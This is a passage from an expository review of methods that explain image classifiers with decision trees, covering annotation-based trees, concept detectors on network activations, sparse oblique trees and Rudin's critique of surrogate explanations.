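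Three kinds of analysis relate the columns to the predicted classes. The main one is a chi-square test of whether a feature and the predicted class are independent. Balayn and colleagues kept features with a p-value below 0.05 and ranked them by Cramér's V, which for a yes/no feature is

V = √(χ² / n)

Here χ² is the test statistic and n is the number of images. With two predicted classes, V is 0 if the feature and the class are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The program also adds columns for absent features and for pairs of features, and tests those. Association rule mining searches for sets of features that occur with a class more often than expected by chance. Decision trees are the third tool.

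### Biases with a known answer

Explanations of a trained network normally can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows for certain what the network responds to. Balayn and colleagues created a known answer by planting biases in the training data. They took 49,000 photographs of pedestrians labelled male or female, stamped different text on the two classes, and trained networks on them. For a further dataset, they added no text but selected photographs so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away.

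| Dataset | Photographs of women | Photographs of men | Among the top features (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | date | date and time | hour, minute (0.93) |
| Colour | white date | yellow date | yellow year (0.96), yellow (0.94) |
| Date and city | date; or date, time and city | date and time; or date and city | no city and no minute (0.50), city and no hour (0.46) |
| Coloured date | white date; or yellow date and time | yellow date; or white date and time | yellow hour (0.60), white minute (0.53) |
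| Orientation | seen from behind | seen from the front | hair, neck (0.6 to 0.7) |

For the first dataset, Balayn and colleagues report that the tests, the mined rules and the decision tree all picked out the hours and minutes. (Their text links these to the female class, although they describe putting the times on the photographs of men, so one of the two statements must be a slip.)

The date-and-city and coloured-date datasets are much harder. In the first, only the combination of time and city distinguishes men from women. This is the same pattern as an ambulance with a light or a stripe but not both, and it gives CART no basis for a first split. SECA passed this test mostly because it used ready-made columns such as "city and no hour". A tree given only the single features might well have failed. The V values of about 0.5 are close to the maximum, since a column that perfectly marks one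 of four equally common combinations has a V of √(1/3), or about 0.58.

Balayn and colleagues took training accuracy close to 1 as confirmation that the networks had learned the planted clues. This is weak evidence, since a large network can fit its training images in other ways, such as by memorising them. Moving the stamps to photographs of the other class and counting the changed predictions would have been more convincing.

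SECA also revealed a pattern that nobody had planted. On the original pedestrian photographs, the highest-ranked features were long hair for women and short hair for men. Balayn and colleagues concluded that the network relied mainly on a stereotype about hairstyles and not on body shape. Discoveries like this make the view attractive, because high accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed the pattern.

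The results for the sharks, lobsters and tench were less clear-cut. Balayn and colleagues compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with a copy they had trained further on these three classes alone, expecting the copy to depend more on backgrounds. As expected, grass (0.58) and trees (0.47), which surround the anglers holding tench, appeared only for the copy. But their table lists water for both networks, at about 0.7 for the copy and 0.6 for the original, although they write that the background features were not relevant for the original.

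### What the trees added

For two predicted classes, Cramér's V and the first split of a tree contain the same information. If G is the Gini impurity at the top node and Δ is the decrease from splitting on a feature, then

V² = Δ / G

In the ambulance example, G is 0.5. The light has a decrease of 0.262, which gives a V of 0.72, and the stripe has a decrease of 0.18, which gives a V of 0.6. CART always splits first on the feature with the largest V, so a tree can add to the tests only from the second level down.

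In SECA, the tree's first split for the original pedestrian photographs was on "long", which agreed with the tests. From the second level down, however, background objects ranked as high as the ear and neck, which were more important according to the other tools. Balayn and colleagues concluded that the tree had overfitted, or adapted to chance patterns in the sample, because it had 78 features to choose from and only 300 photographs. They advise reading single features only from the top levels when images are scarce, and extracting rules only if they are accurate, while considering how many images they cover. This advice is sensible, but it removes much of the benefit of a tree, because the main reason to fit one is to find combinations of features, and these appear only below the first split.

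The importance scores support the same conclusion. For the photographs with the planted orientation, "long" scored 0.275, while the other listed features, including neck, ear, car and road, scored between 0.02 and 0.06. But the tests had ranked "hair" above "long" for these photographs, so a tree fitted on the same columns with Gini impurity should have split on "hair" first. Balayn and colleagues do not explain the difference.

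A path in the tree can easily mislead readers about what the network has learned. One rule predicts "male" if a photograph has no "long", no "ear", no "background", no "black" and no "road", and it is accurate for 96% of the 25 photographs it covers. All five conditions are absences, and "no ear" seems to be the wrong way round, because the tests had associated visible ears with men. The rule need not contradict the tests, because photographs with a visible ear went down a different branch, which may have led to "male" even more often. "No ear" is on this path because these are the photographs that were left, not because the network treats a hidden ear as a sign of a man.

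With enough data, a tree can be far more convincing. *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) fits a CART tree of depth four to the predictions of a network that recognises a mathematical property of 7 by 7 grids of numbers. The tree had 73 features available, about as many as SECA's, but it was fitted on 36,000 examples. All its splits used just two of the features. A computer can generate any number of such grids and calculate their features exactly, whereas a person has to annotate each additional photograph.

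### What the annotations cost

Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 photographs per task to find out how many SECA needs. They used 400 to produce a reference list of features and drew samples of different sizes from the rest. With 100 photographs they recovered the features with a V above 0.4, and with 300 they recovered nearly all those above 0.2. These figures measure consistency rather than correctness, because the reference list comes from the same method. They also apply only to single features, and the lower splits of a tree need more photographs.

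The researchers did the annotation themselves for the planted-bias tests. In a separate experiment, they hired three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each batch of ten photographs. Each worker took 28 minutes per batch on average, so 300 photographs took 42 hours of paid work.

With the most detailed vocabulary, only 48% of the features found through the crowd matched the researchers' own list, and the crowd's features covered 61% of that list. Balayn and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to wording, such as "oyster" where they had written "shellfish". They are probably right, but wording can change the tree. If half the annotators write "oyster" and the other half "shellfish", and the program fails to merge the two, one strong feature becomes two weak ones and CART may split on something else. The program also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antennae with network equipment.

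How finely the annotations divide an object can change which feature ranks highest. When the annotations listed the parts of the shark separately, each part had a V of about 0.65 or less, below the background's 0.74. Merging the parts into a single feature raised V to 0.83. The same network can therefore appear to depend mainly on the water or mainly on the shark.

### Trees that predict mistakes

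Developers often care more about when a classifier fails than about what it does in general. The same table can show when it fails if the last column records whether the prediction was wrong instead of the predicted class.

Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, proposed this in the same year as Lad's project. They produced "specification sheets" describing when a system that recognises faces or animal species is likely to fail, for example when the picture is blurry or the face is turned to the side. They used a form of logistic regression instead of a tree. It sets most of the attribute weights to zero, which keeps the sheets short. The sheets predicted failures better than several other methods, and lay people could follow them easily.

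*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a method that fits trees on features taken from a second network instead of human annotations. This network is trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, which tends to make its features easier to recognise when displayed as pictures. For each class, Barlow selects the twenty features that carry the most information about the classifier's errors and fits a tree at most three levels deep. People interpret the selected features only afterwards, by looking at example images and heat maps.

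One tree covers photographs of purses, 31% of which the network misclassified. When a feature that appeared to represent a buckle was weak, the error rate was 42%. These photographs accounted for 64% of all the errors, so the error rate for the other purses was about 21%. Singla and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to buckles. In another case, the network's predictions of "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, were wrong more often when the picture showed no dog collar.

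Fidelity is useless for a tree like the one for purses, because both leaves contain more correct predictions than errors. The tree therefore labels everything "correct" and appears to have learned nothing. Singla and colleagues instead average the leaves' error rates, weighting each by its share of the errors. For the purses this is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.343, compared with an overall error rate of 0.309. The weights sum to 1, so at least one leaf must have an error rate as high as this weighted average.

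Naming the features afterwards worked fairly well. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of images. Ten could describe the features in both groups, and the other four could describe them in one. Some features were hard to name because they mixed two things, such as sky and wires. One participant noticed that a feature in the tree for seat belts seemed to detect hair.

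This kind of tree is more useful for repairing a classifier than for finding out what it has learned. A feature that the classifier always uses successfully causes no errors, so it never appears in the tree. A feature that does appear may only mark difficult images. Blur increases the error rate of almost any classifier, but that doesn't mean the classifier looks for blur. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) similarly notes that the wider search for groups of images with many errors, called slices, is not designed to show which misleading features a model uses.

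### Annotation by vision-language models

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues saw no way to automate the annotation. The program they tried outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it "bus". Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, have since made automatic annotation practical, and most of the recent work uses it to look for errors.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used a GPT model for all the work that SECA gave to people. The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture (such as "image sharpness"), lists their possible values, and assigns one to every image. The program then searches combinations of up to three values instead of fitting a CART tree. It drops combinations with fewer than ten images and reports as "slices" those where accuracy is at least 0.2 below overall accuracy. For a network that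 classifies five kinds of bear, this produced 1,086 slices, one of which suggested that the network confuses white teddy bears with polar bears.

With so many combinations, some slices will look bad by luck. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, about one in twenty random groups of ten images will have an accuracy of 50% or less. Chen and colleagues therefore needed to check the slices on new images, which they did in two ways. First, GPT predicted further combinations that should be difficult, and accuracy on these was 18% lower than overall. Second, they retrained the network with 500 extra images chosen from the worst slices, which raised accuracy from 0.780 to 0.839. Adding 500 images chosen at random raised it to 0.817, so the slices contain useful information, but most of the improvement came from having more data.

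Neither check measures how often the annotations are correct. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong annotations hardly change the average accuracy of a slice. This holds if the annotation errors are random. But if the vision-language model and the classifier tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, such as dark or cluttered ones, the wrong annotations will be concentrated among the pictures the classifier gets wrong, where they distort the results most.

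Other recent systems use text at different points. In *VISLIX* (2025), a model answers set questions about the weather, the lighting and hidden parts of an object, and GPT summarises the answers into an explanation for each slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses existing text, such as the reports that accompany medical images. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) takes its list of attributes from a vision-language model, whereas an earlier method needed manual labels. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) has a model name the things in a picture and then erase them one at a time to see whether the classifier's confidence drops.

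*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) is the closest successor to SECA's use of planted biases, though it studies sound. Its method isolates the segments of a recording that explain a classifier's decision, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to extract the recurring concepts. In tests on collections of recordings with and without a misleading correlation, the method reliably revealed, for example, that a classifier recognised applause by the accompanying laughter. This is a better check than asking whether the descriptions sound plausible, because the researchers knew which correlations the data contained.

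Claims about what the resulting rules mean have become more modest since Lad's project. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain the classification of bees with rules written by experts, such as a green head and pollen on the hind legs but no fuzzy body. Trained predictors estimate which of these features appear in a photograph, and the program selects the rule that best fits those estimates and the predicted class. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

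None of these systems fits a CART tree to the predicted class, so the evidence on whether machine annotations would suit one is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models classify pictures by answering a decision tree's questions one by one. On all four datasets, every model did worse this way than when asked for the class directly. The models were also better at recalling which attributes a class has than at recognising those attributes in a picture, by 9.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12.6 for Llama 3.2 and 13.8 for Qwen-VL Max. All three models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

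A model used for annotation may recognise a motorbike and answer "yes" to "wheel" from general knowledge, even though the wheels are outside the frame. The table would then hide the classifier's errors, as the cleaned bird labels do. To check for this, people could annotate a sample of pictures in which familiar parts are hidden and compare their answers with the model's.

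## The view that the features must be found inside the network

An annotator who writes "yes" under "bed" records that the photograph shows a bed, not that the classifier detected it. A network could recognise bedrooms by soft lighting and patterned curtains without computing anything that corresponds to a bed. A tree fitted on the annotations would still split on "bed", because nearly all bedrooms have one. SECA's saliency maps limit the annotators to areas that affect the output, but a person still decides what those areas contain.

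People who raise this objection still use a decision tree, but instead of human-annotated features, they let it split only on features found in the network's intermediate activations.

### Activations

The networks in this line of work are convolutional. Each layer has many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern. The filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position in the picture. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022), which describes a tool of the same name, concentrates on the last convolutional layer, because filters in the first layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and filters in later layers to more complex shapes.

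The activations have no names, so researchers have to attach words to them. Some train a detector to recognize a named feature, such as "wheel", from all of a layer's activations. Others find which object each filter responds to most.

### Training a detector for each feature

In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) built feature detectors for ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They took their feature labels from Broden, counted a feature as present in an image if any pixel had its label, and kept only the roughly 200 features with at least 1,000 examples.

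They ran the Broden photographs through the network and stored the activations of one layer for each. For every feature they then trained a linear detector, or probe, on equal numbers of photographs with and without it. If v is the list of activations for a photograph, the detector for feature c computes

s = w · v + b

and answers "yes" if s is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b for that feature and leaves the network unchanged. Where a layer had too many activations, Chyung and colleagues first averaged them over positions and compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few weighted sums. They discarded every detector that was right on less than 75% of the validation images.

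The detectors are deliberately linear, so they can only add up evidence that the activations already contain. A more powerful detector could compute whether a wheel is present even if the network had not, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network contains that feature.

Chyung and colleagues next took photographs from another collection, Natural Images, for which they had no feature annotations. They ran these through the network and recorded each detector's yes-or-no output and the class the network returned. This produced the same kind of table as before, with detectors in place of annotators. They fitted the tree to it with scikit-learn's version of CART.

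This removes the shortage of annotated photographs that made SECA's tree overfit. Once the detectors exist, the tree can use any number of unannotated photographs. Chyung and colleagues report that predicting the features and fitting the tree took a few seconds.

### Wheels and eyebrows

The Natural Images dataset has 6,899 photographs in eight classes. Chyung and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer for these classes. In a smaller experiment, they used only the 3,499 photographs of flowers, dogs, cars and people. A tree with a maximum depth of five matched the network's predictions 91.3% of the time, and deeper trees were hardly better. One of its paths goes from "wheel" to "car", and another goes from "eyebrow" without "wheel" to "person".

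These four classes are easy to tell apart, so the splits would look sensible for almost any accurate classifier. A tree fitted on human annotations would probably have had very similar splits. The experiment shows that detectors can replace annotators on an easy task, but it includes no case where the annotations would have been misleading and the detectors were not.

Of ResNet50's four main blocks of layers, the third gave the most accurate detectors (84.4% on average) and the best trees. But the output layer receives the activations of the fourth block, so the tree describes information from an earlier stage of the network, some of which may never reach the output.

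Detectors for colours such as black, grey and white were the most accurate, but this may reveal little about the network. Almost every photograph contains some black pixels, so a detector that always output "yes" would also be right most of the time unless the groups with and without the feature really were equal in size. Chyung and colleagues describe reducing only the group without the feature, which doesn't help when that group is already the smaller one.

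### Two functions in place of one

Kazhdan and colleagues use similar detectors in CME, but they also ask whether a given network suits this kind of explanation at all. Suppose the network computes f(x) for a picture x. They look for a function p that turns the picture into feature values and a function q that turns the feature values into a class, such that

f(x) ≈ q(p(x))

They call a network "concept-decomposable" if such a pair approximates it well. The definition depends on the list of features, so a network may meet it with one list but not another.

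To build p, they train a detector for every feature at every layer and keep, for each feature, the layer with the lowest error, so no single layer has to suit both simple and complex features. A feature can have more than two values. For example, "shape" can be square, ellipse or heart, whereas three separate yes/no detectors might give positive results for both square and heart at once. For q, they tried decision trees and logistic regression, with the network's own predictions as the target.

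Kazhdan and colleagues ran their first tests on dSprites, a collection of computer-generated pictures that each show one white shape, of varying kind, size, rotation and position, on a black background. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name both shape and size, which gives 18 classes. Both networks classified every test picture correctly. The first network must therefore have information about shape and the second about shape and size, while neither needs rotation or position.

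With 100 labelled pictures, the detectors recovered the necessary features accurately and the others poorly. For comparison, Kazhdan and colleagues ran Net2Vec, an older method that averages the activations of a convolutional layer over positions and trains yes/no detectors on the averages. For the birds, they also ran Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, a separate network that predicts the annotated features and then uses only those predictions to identify the species. The table gives each method's fidelity.

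| Task | CME | Net2Vec | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 24.5% | – |
| Shape and size | 99.3% | 38.3% | – |
| Bird species | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the class in the first task is the shape, so a detector near the output only has to read off the network's predicted class, and the tree only has to copy it. The poor recovery of rotation and position is more interesting because it suggests that these networks had discarded much of the information they did not need, and that a feature's presence in the activations was therefore a good sign that it mattered.

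Net2Vec scored 24.5%, while a model that always answered "square" would be right for about a third of the pictures. The network was perfectly decomposable, yet anyone who had tried only Net2Vec would have concluded that shape did not explain the network. Low fidelity can therefore come from bad detectors as well as from a network that responds to something else.

### The birds

Kazhdan and colleagues explained an Inception-v3 network that identified the bird species correctly in 82.7% of the test photographs. They used the 112 cleaned features and 15 labelled photographs per species. The extracted model agreed with the network only 74.4% of the time, so they concluded that the network was not concept-decomposable and relied on information outside those features. They cite the bottleneck model as support, because they treat it as the upper limit of what anyone can learn about these features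 from the photographs, and its agreement was only slightly higher.

The 74.4% figure is low. A person who knew the true species of every bird, but nothing about the network, would agree with it on 82.7% of the photographs, because the network is right that often.

Still, the extracted model reproduced something specific to the network. It matched the network's answer for 74.4% of the photographs and the true species for 70.8%, so the two must have given the same wrong species for at least 3.6% of the photographs, or about a fifth of the network's errors. Part of that overlap comes from photographs that are hard for any model, because by the same calculation the bottleneck model gave the same wrong species as the network for at least 1.8%.

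The detectors were a large part of the problem. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that average accuracy doesn't show how errors accumulate. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time and never fail on the same photograph, 20% of the photographs have at least one wrong feature. They counted the errors per photograph and found that a quarter of the test photographs had at least four wrong features out of 112. Because many bird species differ in only a few features, four errors can easily change the answer.

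In a last test, Kazhdan and colleagues replaced the detectors' answers with the cleaned labels. A logistic regression on all 112 labels then identified 96.4% of the birds, and 32 of the labels were enough for more than 96%. They inferred that the network could gain about 14 percentage points by learning those 32 features. That seems too optimistic. Every photograph of a species has the same cleaned labels, so the labels act as a code for the species, and the 96.4% score mainly shows that few species share a code. Some labels also describe parts that are out of view, and training cannot teach a network to read those from the photograph.

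### POEM's three conditions

POEM, a method by Dadvar and colleagues, starts from single filters instead of detectors for a whole layer. It names the filters with a later version of Network Dissection. A separate segmentation model marks the objects, parts, textures and colours in each photograph, and POEM gives each filter the name of the feature that overlaps most with its activations. The segmentation model replaces human annotators, so the names come from the same photographs whose classifications the tree will explain.

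A name alone does not decide what goes into the table. POEM records "bed" for a photograph only if it meets three conditions:

1. The segmentation model finds a bed in the photograph.
2. A filter named "bed" is highly active, which means that some part of its activation map exceeds a threshold, such as its 99th percentile over all the photographs.
3. The bed covers at least half of the highly active area.

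A filter named "bed" might respond to a sofa, which the first condition excludes, or only to the window in a photograph of a bedroom, which the third excludes. Dadvar and colleagues criticise two related tools, ERIC and CNN2DT, for checking only the filter's activity. They also drop features that remain in fewer than 1% of the photographs.

POEM then searches for rules with CART, Explanation Tables and Interpretable Decision Sets. Explanation Tables choose a small set of patterns that together give as much information as possible about the predicted classes. Interpretable Decision Sets balance how many images the rules cover, how often they hold and how short they are. The patterns in an explanation table can overlap, unlike the paths of a tree, so a rule about a sofa can be "sofa" instead of "no bed, no work surface, sofa".

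POEM reports the support and confidence of each rule. Support is the share of images that have the features in the rule, and confidence is the share of those images that the network assigned to the rule's class. By default, POEM ranks the rules by support times confidence, divided by the number of features. It also reports how often the network was right on the images that fit each rule.

The example in the paper is a ResNet-18 that distinguishes bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with an accuracy of 92.4%. The rule "bed, therefore bedroom" has a support of 19% and a confidence of 99%. Work surfaces are a similarly reliable sign of kitchens, and sofas of living rooms. Tiles are a weaker sign, since the network classified 14% of the photographs with "tile" as something other than a kitchen. A user can open these photographs to see whether they show tiled bedrooms, have a wrong label, or were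 misclassified.

The three classes are equally common in the source collection, so the network may have returned "bedroom" for about a third of the photographs. If it did, the support of the bed rule implies that it covers only about 56% of those predictions, although nearly every photograph of a bedroom presumably shows a bed. For the remaining predictions, the network may have responded to something else, or the thresholds may have been too strict. Dadvar and colleagues do not report how often a complete tree or set of rules agrees with the network, so the example shows that some rules are reliable but not how much of the network's behaviour they cover.

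### Filters with names and features without them

An earlier approach changed the network to make its features easier to name. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) required each filter in a high layer to represent a specific part of an object. Chyung and colleagues object that this means retraining the whole network first, which would leave an auditor explaining a different network from the one in use.

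*Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Jia, Lin and colleagues, presents CNN2DT, which explains a network without modifying it. The method divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, fits a decision tree to the classifier, and uses Network Dissection to name the neurons in the tree's splits. The tree for a VGG16 network with ten classes had a fidelity of 75%. Among its limitations, the paper lists neurons that respond to several things and neurons that people cannot interpret.

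Two other methods do not need a list of names. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) describes ACDTE, which groups similar image regions automatically, trains a linear detector for each group and fits a shallow tree to the detectors' outputs. The paper also introduces TreeICE, which divides the activations into recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that approximates a table of numbers by adding up a few basic components. CART then splits on the strength of each pattern, and five example photographs at every node illustrate the pattern.

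For a ResNet50 trained on birds, TreeICE had an average fidelity of 78.7%, about ten points below the 88.9% of a linear model using the same patterns. The linear model had an advantage because it took its weights directly from the network's output layer. Mutahar and Miller also ran an experiment with people and concluded that the tree was easier to interpret.

### Why CART struggles with raw activations

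Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov argue in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) that CART is at fault. Each CART split compares one feature with a threshold, but the final layers of a network take weighted sums of many activations. Suppose a network returned "ambulance" whenever activation A was greater than activation B. CART can only compare A or B with a fixed number at each split, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Every step needs another split and enough images to place it.

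An oblique split tests a weighted sum, such as A − B ≥ 0, and gets the example right in one question. With thousands of activations the sum could become unreadable, so Hada and colleagues keep it sparse, which means that most of the weights are zero. They minimise

loss + λ × Σ|w|

Here the loss measures the tree's errors, Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute weights in all the splits, and a larger λ gives fewer non-zero weights. The algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), starts with a full tree of random splits and improves it one level at a time, from the leaves up, while the rest stays fixed. At each node it finds which branch currently suits each image better and fits a small logistic regression to send the images there. It repeats this many times, whereas CART never revises a split.

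Hada and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on a VGG16 network that distinguishes 16 ImageNet classes, including goldfish and warplanes. The trees' inputs were the 8,192 activations of the network's last convolutional layer.

| Model | Nodes | Activations used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | 8,192 | 6.8% |
| Sparse oblique tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.9% |
| Sparser oblique tree | 31 | 408 | 9.6% |
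| CART | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |

The error rates are relative to the true classes, so they don't measure fidelity to the network. Hada and colleagues also trained the trees on the true classes, arguing that this makes no difference when the network gets 99.8% of its training images right. But training this way leaves out the network's mistakes, which a surrogate tree is supposed to reproduce. The CART tree must still disagree with the network on at least 14% of the test images, because their error rates differ by that much. The oblique tree's predictions were almost identical to the network's.

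Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's results in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* help separate the two possible causes, the type of split and the method of searching for it. On pictures of clothing, the best CART tree had 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%. A TAO tree limited to one activation per split still needed 4,400 nodes and had an error of 21.8%. An oblique tree, which splits on weighted sums of activations, had 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%, so most of the improvement came from the weighted sums and a little from better optimisation.

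CART on named features is compatible with this view. Chyung and colleagues' wheel detector is a weighted sum of activations, so a CART split on "wheel" is an oblique split on those activations. In their tree, the Broden labels determine the weights of each sum, and CART only selects among the sums. The algorithm for a sparse oblique tree instead chooses the weights to match the classes as well as possible.

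However, nobody knows what the sums mean. The 39-node tree has 19 splits and uses 1,366 different activations, at least 72 per split on average. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they still have no systematic way to tell which concepts such activations encode. They could interpret the sparser tree only by looking at which classes it grouped together. School buses, fire engines and warplanes were in one branch, and killer whales, speedboats and coral reefs were in another, which suggests that the network responds partly to the surroundings.

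### Present in the activations but not used

The main reply to this view is that a network may compute a feature without using it for the class in question. In the experiment with the four classes, Chyung and colleagues retrained only the output layer, but their detectors took input from an earlier layer. If they had trained the output layer to ignore everything related to wheels, the wheel detector's output would have been the same. The detectors therefore show what a network trained on ImageNet computes, but not what the new output layer does with it.

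CART then splits on "wheel" because the detector's output matches the predicted class, which is the same kind of evidence as before. Looking inside the network rules out features it does not compute. But in the ambulance example, detectors might work for both the flashing light and the roof bar, and the tree would still not show which of them affected the network's output.

Kazhdan and colleagues trained each dSprites network for a single narrow task, which may explain why features not needed for that task were hard to recover. By contrast, a network that has learned the thousand classes of ImageNet probably computes many features that are irrelevant to telling a flower from a dog.

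POEM's conditions establish that a filter responds to the bed, but they do not establish that this response makes "bedroom" more likely either. This would be easy to check in a ResNet-18, because the output layer multiplies the averaged response of each final filter by a weight for each class. Dadvar and colleagues do not report the weights from the "bed" filters to "bedroom".

Hada and colleagues accept that inferring what a network uses from what a tree uses is risky, and they tested the inference on the network itself. Because activations in their network are never negative, setting those with negative weights at a split to zero ensures that the weighted sum is not negative, so every image takes the same branch. They combined such changes along a path, applied them to the activations, and let the network's remaining layers, rather than the tree, compute the class.

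Changing about 200 of the 8,192 activations was enough to make the network return almost any chosen class for nearly all images. This alone proves little, since overwriting the activations with those of a typical image could also force a class. Two other results are stronger evidence. Suppressing the activations linked to a class usually stopped the network from returning it, although this worked better for some classes than others. And when Hada and colleagues removed the 83% of activations that the tree did not use, the network classified the images about as well as before.

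That is direct evidence that the network uses certain groups of activations, but the activations are unnamed. Someone could run the same test on the wheel detector by removing its weighted sum from the activations and checking whether the network still returns "car". Chyung and colleagues did not try this. Even if the test succeeded, it would only show that the network uses whatever the detector responds to, which might not be wheels, so it would not replace tests that change the picture.

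### Mistakes by the detectors

Like the invented motorbike tree, a detector with 84% accuracy on balanced data can produce mostly false positive results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a wheel, and the detector misclassifies 16% of the photographs with a wheel and 16% of those without. Only 84 of its 228 positive results are then correct. The 75% cut-off allows detectors with even lower accuracy.

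Random errors like these lower the fidelity, which a reader will at least notice, but errors that correlate with the class are more dangerous because they raise it. In Broden, most wheels presumably belong to vehicles, so a wheel detector can do well by responding to the whole vehicle. It would then detect wheels on a car even when a hedge hides them. The path from "wheel" to "car" would agree with the network almost perfectly, but it would show little more than that the network returns "car" when its activations indicate a car. POEM's first condition offers some protection, as long as the segmentation model does not make the same mistake. A better check, as with annotation by vision-language models, is to compare the detectors' outputs with human annotations on photographs with hidden parts.

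Human annotations also contain errors, but unlike a detector's errors, they do not depend on the network under study. If "wheel" is missing from a tree, the network may not use wheels, or it may represent them in a way that a linear detector cannot detect. Likewise, a difference in splits between two networks' trees may only reflect a difference in the detectors.

### Access to the network

All these methods need the network's activations, so an outside auditor who sees only the predicted classes cannot use them. The detectors are also specific to one network and one layer. Each time the network is retrained, someone has to train and check them again, although the Broden labels can stay the same.

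## The view that a surrogate leaves too much unexplained

The tree disagrees with the classifier on some images, whether people or detectors supply the features. The researchers discussed so far mostly treat these disagreements as something to minimize. Others see them as a reason not to explain classifiers with surrogates at all.

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate always matched the original model's output, nobody would need the original, because people could use the readable surrogate instead. If the outputs sometimes differ, the surrogate misdescribes the original in those cases. A surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong about one case in ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust it on any. Rudin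 suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

She adds that anyone who uses a surrogate has two models to debug, a problem that *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls "double trouble". An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Her example is two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they can't explain why the network would choose one class over the other.

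### The dilemma with annotated images

The first half of Rudin's argument doesn't quite fit a tree fitted on annotations. Even a perfectly faithful tree could not replace the classifier, because someone would have to look at every new photograph and record whether it shows a wheel. To work without people, the tree would need a program that recognises the features, and the two together would be a new classifier of the kind Rudin recommends.

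The second half applies better, but a tree gives some indication of where it is unreliable. In the ambulance example, the tree matched the classifier on 95% of the vehicles with neither a light nor a stripe, but only 56% of those with a stripe and no light. A reader can rely on the first rule and treat the second as little better than a guess, although the tree doesn't identify the individual exceptions.

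Rudin also argues that if we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the classifier. A poor surrogate gives nobody a reason to trust the classifier, but the argument goes too far if it means that a poor surrogate is evidence against the classifier, which may be right where the tree is wrong. Even high agreement may not be enough for trust, since the tree and the classifier can reach the same class through different features.

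### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin would rather build models that need no separate explanation, at least for decisions with serious consequences. She disputes that such models are usually less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as well. She also argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. She presents this as a theory that still needs support.

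The three rules work because age and past offences are already meaningful columns in a table. An image classifier starts from pixels, which aren't meaningful in that way, so a readable one has to find meaningful features first.

A concept bottleneck model does this with human annotations. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per annotated feature, and train each unit to predict its feature. The rest of the network receives only these predictions. They tried three ways of training the two parts:

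- separately, with the second part learning from the true annotations;
- one after the other, with the second part learning from the first part's predictions;
- jointly, with a weight that sets how much the features matter compared with the final class.

On the 200 bird species, the joint model's error rate was 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two versions. For grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. The joint model got 3.1% of the bird features wrong, or three to four of the 112 in each photograph. Linear detectors fitted afterwards to an ordinary network got 9.3% wrong, or about ten per photograph. This difference is an argument for training a network on the features instead of looking for them afterwards.

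Users can also correct a feature. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can change that value and read off the new grade. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the network's prediction of the feature, not the feature itself. The correction shows exactly how the grade depends on the "bone spur" unit, but not what in the x-ray the unit responds to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the units did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

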